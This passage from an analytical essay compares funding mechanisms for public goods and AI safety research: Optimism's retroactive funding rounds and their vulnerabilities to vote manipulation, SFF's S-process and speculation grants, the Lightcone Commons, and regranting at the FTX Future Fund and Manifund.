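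The large funder's other option is to buy shares at a higher price, but this doesn't help much either. If the company will never earn anything, the shares will never pay out, and the funder has in effect paid a prize to the early investors.

Shares have one clear advantage over certificates, which is that they cover everything a company does, so nobody can argue about which work is included. But covering everything also gives shareholders a reason to prefer work that sells. AI Safety Tokyo, which remained a volunteer group, ran 14 seminars to help business people use generative AI safely, and said these had less technical safety content than its usual meetings. A company that depended on fees would be tempted to hold more of those seminars and fewer of the usual meetings.

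Few charitable projects are suited to being companies. In a 2025 review of his grants, Alexander estimated that only about a fifth had gone to projects trying to become startups with a market value. Later that year he considered investing in such projects instead of donating to them, but worried, among other things, that owning part of a company might make it awkward to fund its competitors. This is a serious problem in a field as small as AI safety. Chen acknowledged that much of the best safety work happens at nonprofits, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and MATS, which trains researchers.

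For work without customers, a large funder could act as the customer by committing money in advance to buy results. This would make payment more likely than it was in the 2024 market, where it was very uncertain. The effect would be the same for a company with shares and a charity with certificates.

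## Optimism's retroactive funding rounds and how votes can be manipulated

Optimism has spent far more on finished work than all of Manifund's certificate rounds combined. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon et al., 2025) puts the total for the first four rounds at over $100 million. The recipients were mostly builders of blockchain software, not AI safety researchers. But dozens of people judged hundreds of finished projects, and Optimism changed the rules several times and published what had gone wrong. Its rounds are therefore much better evidence than Manifund's of how judges and applicants behave when large sums are at stake.

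### A blockchain with its own money to spend

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain jointly, so no single company controls it. Ethereum is a large blockchain, and Optimism runs a cheaper network that handles transactions and then records them on Ethereum. Both rely on free, widely used programs that are hard to charge for. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) warns that without public funding, the makers of these programs could run out of money.

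Optimism could fund its retroactive rewards with a digital currency it had created itself, the OP token. It reserved 20% of the supply, about 859 million tokens, for this purpose. In late 2023, Blockworks' *Optimism squabbles over public goods funding to VC-backed projects* valued 30 million tokens at about $53 million. A charity running a similar program would have to raise the money first.

Jinglan Wang and others, working with Vitalik Buterin, published Optimism's plan for retroactive funding in July 2021. Leo (2023), in an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, describes a self-governing online group called the Results Oracle that would reward projects for the value they had delivered. It could reward them through tradable project tokens, whose price would reflect how much people expected the Oracle to pay. Investors could then fund projects early, as with impact certificates.

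In practice, Optimism paid the projects directly. After Round 2, Optimism noted that the payments had surprised many recipients, a sign that people were not yet starting or funding projects in the hope of being rewarded.

Optimism calls its voters badgeholders, and each has equal voting power. There were 24 in Round 1, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*, 71 in Round 2, and 145 in Round 3. For Round 2, the Optimism Foundation chose 21 badgeholders and holders of the OP token elected 10. The others had voted in Round 1 or been nominated by fellow badgeholders.

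| Round | Sum | Projects paid | Voting rule | What changed and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autumn 2021 | $1 million | 58 | Quadratic | First trial |
| 2, March 2023 | 10 million OP | 195 | Mean | More voters, and applicants described their results and income to help voters judge them |
| 3, late 2023 | 30 million OP | 501 | Median, with at least 17 votes | One voter could no longer send a project a large sum, and voters could stick to work they knew |
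| 4, summer 2024 | 10 million OP | About 200 | Votes on 16 indicators instead of projects | Round 3 had overwhelmed voters |
| 5, autumn 2024 | 8 million OP | 79 | Median within a category of 20 to 30 projects | Outside experts joined, to test whether they voted differently |
| 6, late 2024 | 2.4 million OP | Three categories of 20 to 30 candidates | Votes on projects within a category | Voters could choose steeper differences in payment, because Round 5 had paid everyone similar amounts |
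| Season 7, 2025 (one of two programs) | 6.6 million OP by July | 200 | A public formula, chosen by vote | Monthly payments based on indicators, to get results faster |

### How the rules add up votes

Suppose voter i gives x_ij votes to project j, and there are N voters. Each rule turns these votes into a score S_j for the project:

Quadratic: S_j = √x_1j + √x_2j + … + √x_Nj

Mean: S_j = (x_1j + x_2j + … + x_Nj) / N

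Median: S_j = the middle value of x_1j, x_2j, …, x_Nj

A project's payment is its share of all the scores, multiplied by the budget B:

Payment_j = B × S_j / (S_1 + S_2 + …).

Under the quadratic rule, a voter must use four times as many votes to add twice as much to a project's score. This encourages people to spread their votes and keeps payments close together. Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) reports that the top project received exactly three times as much as the 25th, compared with more than five times as much in a similar funding round elsewhere. Buterin attributed the smaller gap to the round not squaring the final score, as standard quadratic funding does. With that step, a score three times as high would have earned nine times as much.

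Allocating funds by the mean vote gives each voter control of an equal share of the budget. In Round 2, 69 people voted on 10 million OP, so each could have sent about 145,000 OP to a single project. Using the median vote instead largely prevents individual voters from doing this.

### An attack on each rule

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, describe a way to exploit each rule. (The Optimism Foundation partly funded their research.)

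Voters can attack quadratic voting by trading votes. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 votes each, and Ana cares only about one project and Ben only about another. If each gives all 100 votes to their favorite, each project's score rises by √100 = 10. If they both give 50 votes to each project, each score rises by √50 + √50, or about 14.1, which is √2 times as much. Four people who do the same with four projects double what each project gains.

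The deal depends on trust, however. If Ana keeps her promise but Ben spends all 100 of his votes on his own project, Ben's project gets 10 + √50, or about 17.1. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend changing the voters regularly, because people who won't vote together again have less reason to keep such promises. Secret ballots should help too, since Ana couldn't check how Ben voted.

The attack on the mean works only if the organizers leave blank votes out of the average. Suppose ten voters give a project an average of 100, and five opponents then each give it a tiny fraction of a vote. The total is still about 1,000, but the organizers now divide it by 15 instead of 10, so the mean falls to about 67. Adding k near-zero votes to n real ones multiplies the mean by about n/(n + k).

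Counting every blank as a zero stops this attack, because the organizers then always divide by the same number. According to Briman and colleagues, Round 2 allocated money based on total votes, so the attack would not have worked there. The drawback of counting blanks as zeros is that a project loses money whenever a voter doesn't know enough about it to vote.

If blanks counted as zeros, any project that fewer than half the voters knew would get a median of zero. Round 3 therefore ignored blanks, which left it open to manipulation through near-zero votes. Each pair of these moves the median down one place in the ranking of real votes. The effect depends on the gaps between votes. If a project's ten real votes all lie between 95 and 105, five near-zero votes lower the median by only a few points. But if five voters gave it 50 and five gave it 150, a single near-zero vote cuts the median from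 100 to 50, while lowering the mean only from 100 to 91.

Round 3's 17-vote minimum could make this attack backfire. If a project has 16 votes, an opponent's near-zero vote becomes the 17th, and the project gets paid.

### The simulations

Yu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. They drew each voter's preferences at random in a way that made most voters strongly favor a few projects. To measure an attack's effect, they squared the change in each project's share of the money, added up the squares, divided the total by the sum of the squared original shares and multiplied by 100. A score of zero means the attack didn't change any project's share.

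| Rule | Attack by individual voters | Attack by colluding projects |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.013 to 0.018 | About 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.4 to 0.5 | 9,050 to 9,250 |
| Median | 0.04 to 0.07 | 9,140 to 9,300 |

The gap between 0.25 and 9,200 is weak evidence for their conclusion that quadratic voting is by far the safest rule, because the attacks they compared differ. According to the published formulas, the project attack on the mean and the median replaces everyone else's votes with near-zero ones, whereas the attack on quadratic voting leaves them unchanged. A score of 9,200 is about what would result if four of the 374 projects shared the whole budget, which no small conspiracy could achieve against honest voters.

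The attacks by individual voters also differ between rules. Under the quadratic rule, two people trade votes, while under the others an attacker puts almost everything on one favorite. The mean and the median face the same attack, which distorts the mean roughly ten times as much. Quadratic voting distorts the result even when everyone is honest. Compared with simply adding up preferences, it scored about 1.38 without any attack, far more than vote trading added.

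### Moving phantoms

A single voter can also manipulate a vote by exaggerating. In an example from Briman and colleagues, one voter wants to split the budget 75/25 between two projects and another wants 0/100. The mean is 37.5/62.5. If the first voter claims to want 100/0, the mean becomes 50/50, which is closer to what that voter wants. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. None of the rules in Optimism's first four rounds is strategyproof.

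Voters can manipulate a median-based system because the medians rarely add up to the whole budget and have to be scaled. Briman and colleagues give an example with three voters and three projects, where the medians are 44%, 24% and 19%, or 87% in total. Scaling them up to 100% gives 50.6%, 27.6% and 21.8%. One voter wants 57/24/19. By claiming to want 60/20/20, this voter changes the medians and the scaling, and reduces the total gap between the result and their true preference from 12.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

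Briman and colleagues recommend a rule called utilitarian moving phantoms, which other researchers proposed in 2019. It adds artificial votes, or phantoms, to each project and moves them until the medians add up to 100%, so no scaling is necessary. With three voters, there are four phantoms per project. Two start at 0% and two at 100%, so they cancel out and leave the medians at 44%, 24% and 19%. The rule then raises one of the 0% phantoms by the same amount for every project. When that phantom reaches 28%, the two lower medians have also risen to 28%, and 44 + 28 + 28 = 100. The voter who wanted 57/24/19 gets this result with either ballot, so exaggerating no longer helps.

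Briman and colleagues tested the rule on a simplified version of Round 4's data, with 108 voters and 229 projects. Compared with Optimism's rules, it made bribery more expensive and gave a single voter less influence, and its results changed less when they added random errors to the votes. It also minimizes the total distance between the result and voters' wishes.

However, the new rule can leave a minority with nothing. If two voters give everything to one project and a third voter gives everything to another, the second project gets no money, although a proportional rule would give it a third of the total. In simulations with a known correct answer, the new rule came third in accuracy, behind the quadratic and mean rules, and its advantage over Optimism's median rules was often small. Accuracy arguably matters most for retroactive funding, since the judges are supposed to find out what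 was useful, not divide the money according to their tastes.

A strategyproof rule also does not protect against influence before the vote. If an applicant has charmed or misled a voter, the voter may still honestly report the wrong opinion.

### Lobbying and popularity

In Round 3, applicants needed 17 votes to receive any funding, and many contacted badgeholders to ask for support. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) cites a small, unrepresentative poll in which every badgeholder polled had received more than 15 such messages. Some voters complained that the round had become a popularity contest. One pointed out that a project sure of its 17 votes should contact only its strongest supporters, because lukewarm ones would lower its median vote.

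Voters had little time to check applicants' claims. Of 1,594 applicants, Optimism excluded 967 for spam and other violations, and 643 reached the vote. The median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the round, which would have allowed about 90 seconds for each project on the ballot. Many voted for projects they already knew and liked.

Votes in Round 1 were public, and Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* warned that this invites bribery, including informal bribery, where a voter supports a project to win its team's favor. Voters may also avoid casting a justified negative vote because it could end a friendship. But if votes are secret, honest voters can't see when a few others are backing a worthless project, so they don't know to vote against it. Buterin still favored a secret ballot for the next round. Optimism kept votes public in Round 4 but released only anonymized data from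 Rounds 5 and 6.

### Conflicts of interest

The people best able to judge a project often work in the same field. Optimism asked badgeholders not to vote for anything that would benefit them or people close to them, and some publicly announced where they would abstain. A cofounder of Open Source Observer, which analyzes data for the rounds, listed it and two other organizations (ccerv1 (2023), in *Badgeholder Conflict of Interest Disclosures*). Buterin believed everyone had followed the rule in Round 1. In Round 3, however, badgeholders could publish lists of recommended votes, and Optimism found that a handful had used them to promote their own applications.

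In Round 5, voters reported 19 conflicts of interest among 2,926 votes on projects (0.6%), according to Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*. In Round 6, they reported 79 among 4,170 (1.9%). Because voters reported their own conflicts, the low figures may mean either that conflicts were rare or that voters didn't disclose them.

### Visible work and divided projects

Carl Cervone, a cofounder of Open Source Observer, concluded in *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)* (2024) that voters often reward what they can see over what has the most lasting effect. He acknowledged that his own group had benefited from this. In Round 6, its reports earned 88,000 OP, the most of any entry, while its data systems earned 36,000 OP despite taking much more work.

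Large projects could also earn more by splitting their work into several applications. In Round 5, 80% of voters gave something to every project in their category, so even the lowest-ranked one received 37,000 OP. In a comment on Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, Cervone estimated from memory that a small project typically got a median of 1% to 2% and a large one 3% to 5%. A large project that applied as five small ones could therefore expect 5% to 10%.

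The company Upnode received 285,000 OP for three applications in Round 5, after 62,000 OP in Round 3. Protocol Guild, the top recipient in Round 3, fell from 663,000 OP to 223,000. The two rounds had different budgets and scopes, and separate applications can be honest. But taking the median of votes from people who didn't want to leave anyone out created a clear incentive to split work into several applications.

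### Whether need should count

Voters also argued about whether to pay companies that already had venture capital. Buterin gives the example of a young developer who has a 50% chance of a retroactive reward and a 30% chance of succeeding some other way. If the two are independent, the developer has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing. If voters reserve rewards for people who haven't otherwise succeeded, that chance falls to 20%, which could persuade more people to take the risk.

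Projects have a reason to look poor if voters consider financial need. One badgeholder in Round 3 said an applicant had reported the revenue already received but left out OP tokens it would get after a one-year lock. Buterin wanted voters to give need only a little weight, which seems sensible when they have minutes to examine each applicant's finances.

### Voting on indicators

In Round 3, applicants reported their own results, and the figures were often flattering and impossible to compare. For Round 4, Optimism limited the field to applications running on its family of blockchains and took the figures from public records. Badgeholders chose how much weight to give each of 16 indicators, and the same weights applied to every project. One ballot in the *Retro Funding 4* voting rationale thread put 50% on transaction fees, 25% on the number of transactions and the rest on counts of active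 users. Voting time fell from 16 hours to an average of two.

Anyone can create many accounts on a blockchain, so a program can imitate a crowd of users. Ten of the 16 indicators therefore counted only accounts that seemed to belong to real people. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that some voters thought this filter excluded genuine users, while others thought it still let in bots. Voters could also see how each project scored, so they could choose the weights that would pay their favorite projects the most.

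Projects with open-source code, which anyone may inspect and reuse, could earn a bonus. Auditors found 20 problems among the 94 that qualified. Thirteen projects had files with conflicting licenses, five had code that nobody could match to the running program, and two had not published all their code. These may have been mistakes, but they show how hard it is to verify even a yes-or-no indicator.

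Season 7 went further by having voters choose only the formula. Cervone's *Analyzing the impact of Retro Funding Season 7* reports that the assets people had deposited with participating projects grew by $800 million, or 21%, between January and June 2025. Two projects gained more than $1 billion between them, while deposits at the rest of the top 100 fell by $235 million. Other incentive programs were running at the same time, so Cervone did not claim that retroactive funding caused the growth. Interviews gave a better idea of its effect. Established projects said that the rewards did not change their plans, but some younger ones used them to hire people or keep going.

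Cervone suggested choosing at random which borderline projects to fund, so that Optimism could compare the funded projects with similar ones that got nothing. Without such a test, there is still no good evidence that retroactive funding works better than grants. Open Source Observer had acknowledged this after five rounds.

### The pause in 2026

Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced in January that the retroactive funding program would pause for at least 12 months while Optimism focused on business customers. By August, Optimism had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of the tokens set aside for retroactive rewards. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) forecasts no further payments before May 2027. The Foundation also planned to propose other uses for some or all of the remaining tokens.

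Voters approved another program of up to 1.35 million OP in July 2025 (Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025)), but Optimism later reported that it had started no new programs after Season 7. The risk that Scott Alexander described therefore applies even to a funder with a large reserve and a record of paying.

### A small panel for safety research

A panel of five judges that values finished AI safety research could easily avoid some of these problems. If every judge has to value every project, there are no blanks to exploit with near-zero votes. If the judges assign dollar values instead of dividing a fixed number of votes, they can't use Ana and Ben's trick either.

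But each judge has much more influence than one of 145 badgeholders. Suppose five judges value a project at $10,000, $20,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, and the round uses the median, as the 2023 forecasting round did. The median is $60,000, but if the judge who said $70,000 says zero instead, it drops to $20,000. Two colluding judges who name enormous sums can raise the median to the highest value that any of the other three chose, but no higher.

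Lobbying may be a bigger problem for a panel of five, because an applicant needs to win over only three people. In a field as small as AI safety, the judges will often know the applicants as friends, colleagues or former employees. Votes are also hard to keep secret in such a small group. But a small panel can require written reasons, replace a judge who has a conflict of interest and discuss a suspicious valuation, none of which is easy with 145 voters and 643 projects.

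Judges of safety research could also favor visible work, for example by rewarding a widely read paper more than the software that made its experiments possible. A team might split one result into several papers, which a panel can guard against by valuing the team's related work together. The panel could also rank projects before pricing them, since Open Source Observer found that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying by how much.

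Optimism's indicators are much less useful for AI safety research. A blockchain records every transaction, but no public record shows whether a piece of research made an AI system safer. Citations and downloads are easy to count, but researchers can inflate them by citing each other or downloading their own software, and popular work isn't necessarily useful.

Expert judges should help, though perhaps less with research than with established tools. About half of Round 5's voters were experts, and most badgeholders who answered a survey preferred the experts' choices. If only experts had voted, go-ethereum, a widely used program for running Ethereum, would have received 146,000 OP more than the 235,000 OP it got. But Cervone found that experts and other voters differed least in the research and development category, where payments were also the most even. He had expected a few breakthroughs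 to stand out, and suspected that even the experts had trouble telling the projects apart.

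## Speculation grants at SFF and the Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who gives mostly to work on the risks of advanced AI. SFF was one of the promised buyers in Manifund's 2024 market. It also has its own system for rewarding people who spot good projects early, without certificates or profits. About 40 people can make quick grants with Tallinn's money, and if evaluators later think well of a grant, the person who chose it gets more to give away.

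### How the S-process allocates money

SFF allocates most of its money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators read the applications and estimate the value of the first dollar to each project and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. They discuss these estimates in meetings and revise them. Software then gives each evaluator an imaginary budget and spends a little from each in turn, always on what that evaluator considers the best use of the next dollar, given what each project has already received. Tallinn sets the budgets by estimating, in the same way, what a further dollar would achieve in each evaluator's hands.

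Suppose Maya and Tom are evaluating a tool for inspecting language models and a course for new safety researchers. They value each dollar as follows:

| Money to the project | Maya: tool | Maya: course | Tom: tool | Tom: course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| Second $50,000 | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| Third $50,000 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

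If each has $100,000, Maya spends it all on the tool and Tom spends it all on the course. If the funder trusts Tom more and gives him $150,000 and Maya $50,000, the course gets $150,000 and the tool gets $50,000. But if the funder gives Maya $150,000 and Tom $50,000, both projects end up with $100,000. After Maya spends $100,000 on the tool, she thinks another dollar for it is worth only 20 cents, while the course's second $50,000 is worth 30 cents a dollar, so she gives her last $50,000 to the course.

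A project therefore needs one keen evaluator whom the funder trusts rather than a majority. SFF (2024) divided its 12 evaluators into three tracks that year. One track recommended $419,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, and the other two recommended nothing. SFF also averaged everyone's estimates to create an artificial evaluator, whose recommendations made up $1.69 million of the $19.01 million total. Tallinn could still adjust the final amounts.

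One of the 2026 evaluators complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF runs only one round a year and takes five months from the application deadline to a decision. Speculation grants are meant for projects that can't wait that long.

### How a speculator's budget changes

Each speculator can approve grants alone, sometimes within a week of an application. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (January 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced that he had $200,000 to distribute. The speculators' combined budget grew from about $4 million at first to about $20 million by February 2025. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026.

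An early grant counts toward the amount the S-process later recommends. If a speculator has given a project Y and the evaluators recommend Z, the project gets another Z − Y. If Z is smaller than Y, the project gets nothing more but doesn't have to return any money.

The speculator's own budget changes according to what the evaluators think of the grant. SFF counts the best dollar in the round as worth $1 and values the others relative to it. The new budget is

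New budget = B − g + S × v / V,

where B is the old budget, g is the grant, v is the evaluators' valuation of it, and V is their valuation of all the speculation grants in that round. Tallinn chooses S, the total amount to put back into the speculators' budgets.

In SFF's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to the Beta Institute. The evaluators value this grant at $33,000. Tallinn sets the return at three times that value, so SFF adds $99,000 to Alice's budget, which brings it to $249,000. SFF calls the claim on this later adjustment an "impact future", but the budget is only an entry in a spreadsheet, and Alice never receives any money.

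Alice's budget can also shrink after she makes a grant the evaluators like. Suppose the speculators gave away $5 million, the evaluators value those grants at $4 million, and Tallinn puts back $5 million. The same $33,000 valuation now returns only $41,250, because the evaluators valued the average speculation grant at 80 cents per dollar and Alice's at 66 cents. When S equals the amount the speculators gave away, a budget grows only if its owner's grants were valued above the average per dollar, so all the budgets can grow at once only if Tallinn puts back more than they gave away.

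Like a seed investor, Alice bets early on what a later funder will value. If she bets well, she gains more influence over Tallinn's giving rather than a profit, so no charitable money goes to investors and there is no security to sell. Unlike a donor who relies on ordinary regranting, SFF can start many speculators on modest budgets and judge them by their results, though it still has to choose them.

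Like certificates, the rule suffers from Drescher's distribution mismatch, because SFF's description includes no penalty for a harmful grant beyond losing the amount spent. The mismatch is probably less dangerous here, because a speculator can't get rich from a lucky gamble and SFF can change the rules, which it describes as non-binding.

### What the evaluators made of the 2024 grants

SFF's 2024 list includes 71 organizations that had already received speculation grants. The grants totaled about $4.8 million, roughly a quarter of the $19.86 million SFF expected to distribute in connection with the round.

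| Organization | Speculation grant | Evaluators' recommendation | Total to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,120,000 | $1,621,000 | $1,621,000 |
| Palisade Research | $230,000 | $586,000 | $586,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $10,000 | $522,000 | $522,000 |
| Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab | $480,000 | $32,000 | $480,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $260,000 | $53,000 | $260,000 |

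Only seven organizations had already received more from speculators than the evaluators recommended. The excess came to $850,000, and the last two organizations in the table accounted for about three-quarters of it. These figures may overstate how strongly the two groups agreed, because the list leaves out any organization for which the evaluators recommended nothing.

Many of the grants were also too small to test anyone's judgment. Of the 71, 42 were for $20,000 or less. This is partly because a speculation grant guarantees an applicant a place in the main round, so a speculator can give $10,000 just to get them in. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* kept a speculation grant as a requirement for entry, although evaluators can admit applicants who don't have one. The settlement rule also favors small grants, because the first dollars to a project are worth the most.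 A speculator can safely enlarge their budget by giving $10,000 to an organization that everyone admires, which takes little foresight.

### The Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who had sold Christiano and Grace a share of his fan parties in 2015, designed SFF's speculation grants with Andrew Critch. In July 2026, he opened the S-process to other donors. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected funders to distribute about $20 million in the first round and planned a round every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if others contributed as much. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, tentatively planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each.

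Funders can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators. When several want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose a funder with $10 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $5 million wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000, so the larger funder pays about $67,000 and the smaller one about $83,000. Funders don't have to commit money in advance, but once they lock in their decisions, they must pay within two months or lose access to later rounds.

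Applicants no longer need a speculation grant to enter. Those who need money sooner can approach direct grantors, whom funders authorize to spend a budget on their own judgment. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka encourages funders to add more for excellent choices and to refund part of a grant that narrowly missed the cut. He had tried a similar arrangement in Lightspeed Grants. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the organizers evaluated the choices of people who made urgent grants, then raised or lowered their budgets.

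The refund alone is a weaker incentive than SFF's rule. A direct grantor who backs a project with a one-in-three chance of later support loses two-thirds of the grant on average, and backing a project that is certain to get support only restores the grantor's budget. Unless funders add the optional bonuses, the safest policy is to give early funding to projects that the round would fund anyway. This gets money to those projects faster but doesn't reward anyone for finding a good project that others had missed.

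Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. On a $20 million round, that would be up to $400,000 for evaluators and $600,000 for the platform, though large funders pay lower rates. The published terms don't tie either fee to how the projects turn out. Only the adjustment of direct grantors' budgets depends on later judgments.

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* had announced that the first round's grants were final and invited readers to see what it had funded. The projects had barely had time to start spending the money, so it was too early to tell whether the evaluators had chosen well.

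### Predicting the evaluators

SFF says that a speculator who wants a bigger budget should make grants that the next S-process round will value highly. That round usually comes within a year. If a team needs three years to find out whether a training method makes models safer, the evaluators will judge the grant before there is an answer. They may know more than the speculator did, but they are still mostly forecasting. So the rule rewards speculators for agreeing early with the evaluators' forecasts, whether or not those forecasts turn out to be right.

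SFF answers that speculators don't have to maximize their budgets. Alice may spend some or all of hers on projects the evaluators are unlikely to value. This protects unusual choices for a while, but a speculator who keeps making them will run out of money, even if those choices turn out to be right years later.

The evaluators have a similar incentive to please the funder. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by the same critic, argues that they will say what funders want to hear and recommend what funders will be happy to support, perhaps even more than a foundation's staff would. Habryka replied that a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front, while evaluators with different worldviews criticize one another's recommendations. This is an advantage because a funder can hear the case against a project before paying for it, but the debate doesn't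 show whether the evaluators' forecasts came true.

The 2026 round also raises doubts about how carefully evaluators can judge early grants. They had to skim about 200 applications and form opinions on at least 50, and SFF had told them to expect 30 hours of work. The critic read none of the applications in full and thought several fellow evaluators had entered estimates that didn't reflect their views. One had initially assigned zero value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. A commenter who thought this might refer to them said the choice made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticisms. SFF's organizers replied that evaluators had divided up the detailed work and that they would collect feedback and improve the software. The critic still thought SFF did substantially more good than harm, and guessed that its grants produced over half the value that a better system could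 achieve with the same budget.

### Paying evaluators by volume

An evaluator at the Lightcone Commons can earn more by persuading funders to send more money, but not just by recommending a larger grant to one project. The funder decides how much to send through each evaluator, so more for one project leaves less for the others. Evaluators therefore have a reason to explain their choices well, but also to flatter funders and, when a funder is thinking of saving the money, to argue that plenty of good projects remain.

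The fee also pays evaluators little for checking small projects. They earn $200 on a $10,000 grant and $10,000 on a $500,000 grant, though the small one may take just as long to investigate. Habryka himself thinks many of the most effective grants are small.

He justifies the fee by arguing that foundations rarely attract excellent evaluators and that good pay will help. If the seven people he had confirmed for the first round directed $20 million in equal shares, each would earn about $57,000. He estimated at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation for a new evaluator and 20 to 30 hours of work each round. Funders can read the evaluations before committing and withdraw if they don't like them. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, evaluators may also publish their funding orders, which would let anyone compare their choices with later results. If enough evaluators did, funders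 could eventually send more money through those with the best records, and the fee would then depend indirectly on outcomes.

### The same people in both roles

SFF (2025) named nine of that year's 12 evaluators, and five of those nine are also on its public list of speculators. Four of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round of the Lightcone Commons are on the list too, including Habryka. His organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, received $420,000 in speculation grants in 2024 and a recommendation for $513,500 in total. SFF didn't publish who approved the speculation grants, and its evaluators can't fund organizations with which they have a conflict of interest.

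If Alice is both an evaluator and a speculator, SFF removes her estimates before valuing her own early grants. This stops her from directly raising her own score, but she can still influence colleagues in discussion and help value the other speculators' grants. Because all the speculators share S, marking down the others' grants would increase her portion. It would also steer money away from projects she might like, which limits her incentive to do this.

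Zvi Mowshowitz has taken part in four SFF rounds and is an evaluator for both schemes. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he acknowledges that people can game the S-process to some extent, but argues that they can't do so without being obvious and that SFF shuts out anyone who tries. That is plausible in a small group whose members know one another's views. It is harder to rely on when evaluators are short of time and often enter estimates that don't reflect their views, because a deliberate distortion can then look like a mistake.

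## Regranting at the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

Regrantors at the FTX Future Fund and Manifund had more freedom than SFF's speculators because no formula tied their budgets to anyone's later opinion. Donors instead relied on choosing the right regrantors at the start.

### How a regrant works

The Future Fund invited its first 21 regrantors in February 2022 and took applications from others. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) says readers should expect many of the effective altruists the fund most admired to get no budget, because the fund preferred people without easy access to money. At Manifund, an anonymous donor nominated the five regrantors with the largest budgets in 2023, and Manifund chose 11 more. Manifund (2025) lists selection criteria that include a record of spotting good people early and, ideally, at least five free hours a month.

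Future Fund staff checked each recommended grant for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. These checks went further than Manifund's, which were mainly legal. Staff were also less likely to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist funders already supported.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, 2023 | Manifund, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | More than 100 | 16 | 13 |
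| Budget for each | $100,000 to a few million dollars | About $50,000, or up to about $400,000 | $100,000 or more |
| Total set aside | More than $100 million | $1.8 million | $2.1 million |
| Speed | Usually a decision within 72 hours | Under two weeks expected | Payment in under a week when necessary |
| Regrantors' names | Secret | Public | Public |

The Future Fund's budgets expired after six months. Such deadlines can backfire, as Manifund found at the end of 2023, when three of the regrantors with large budgets hurried to use up what they had left. They recommended more than the remaining money could cover, and Manifund had to refuse two grants it would normally have approved. It doubted that the best opportunities had all happened to appear in the last weeks of the year. Later budgets seem to last longer. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page showed $69,225 still unspent in late 2026, months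 after the 2025–26 cycle had closed. (Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.)

The Future Fund paid its regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, and partly on whether it later funded the projects they had started. Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers. Austin Chen suspected that the Future Fund's system had created bad incentives, and paying people by volume gives them a reason to spend quickly.

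### The Future Fund's trial

By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, according to the Future Fund's first public update. Sixty of the grants, worth $11 million, concerned AI. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent all their money and received more.

Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for roughly three-quarters of the money, while the 110 grants below $50,000 totaled about $2 million. The largest grant, $5 million, went to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety.

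The Future Fund was more excited about regranting than about its open call for applications, which had brought in over 1,700 proposals and taken more than twice as much staff time per dollar. It also thought it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects its regrantors found. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended $175,000 for the student to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, before the student had to answer a competing job offer.

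However, the fund also estimated that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants by value without deferring much to the regrantor. So regrantors mostly brought in projects that the staff liked once they saw them. This is good evidence that regrantors knew about more projects, but it doesn't show that they were better judges.

The fund planned a systematic review in October. One reader pointed out that the fund had partly randomized who received a budget, so it could learn which kinds of grantmaker got better results if it assessed the projects a few years later. It does not seem to have published any such review. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's leaders resigned (Fortune, 2022), warning that they would probably be unable to honor many promised grants. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes recipients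 who never got their money and others who feared having to return it.

When Manifund launched its own program, it put the Future Fund's regrants at about $100 million, but that seems to be the amount set aside. The whole fund had awarded $132 million by mid-June and $160 million by September 1, according to Fortune. Even if regrantors awarded the entire increase, their total by then would be about $59 million.

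### Manifund takes up the model

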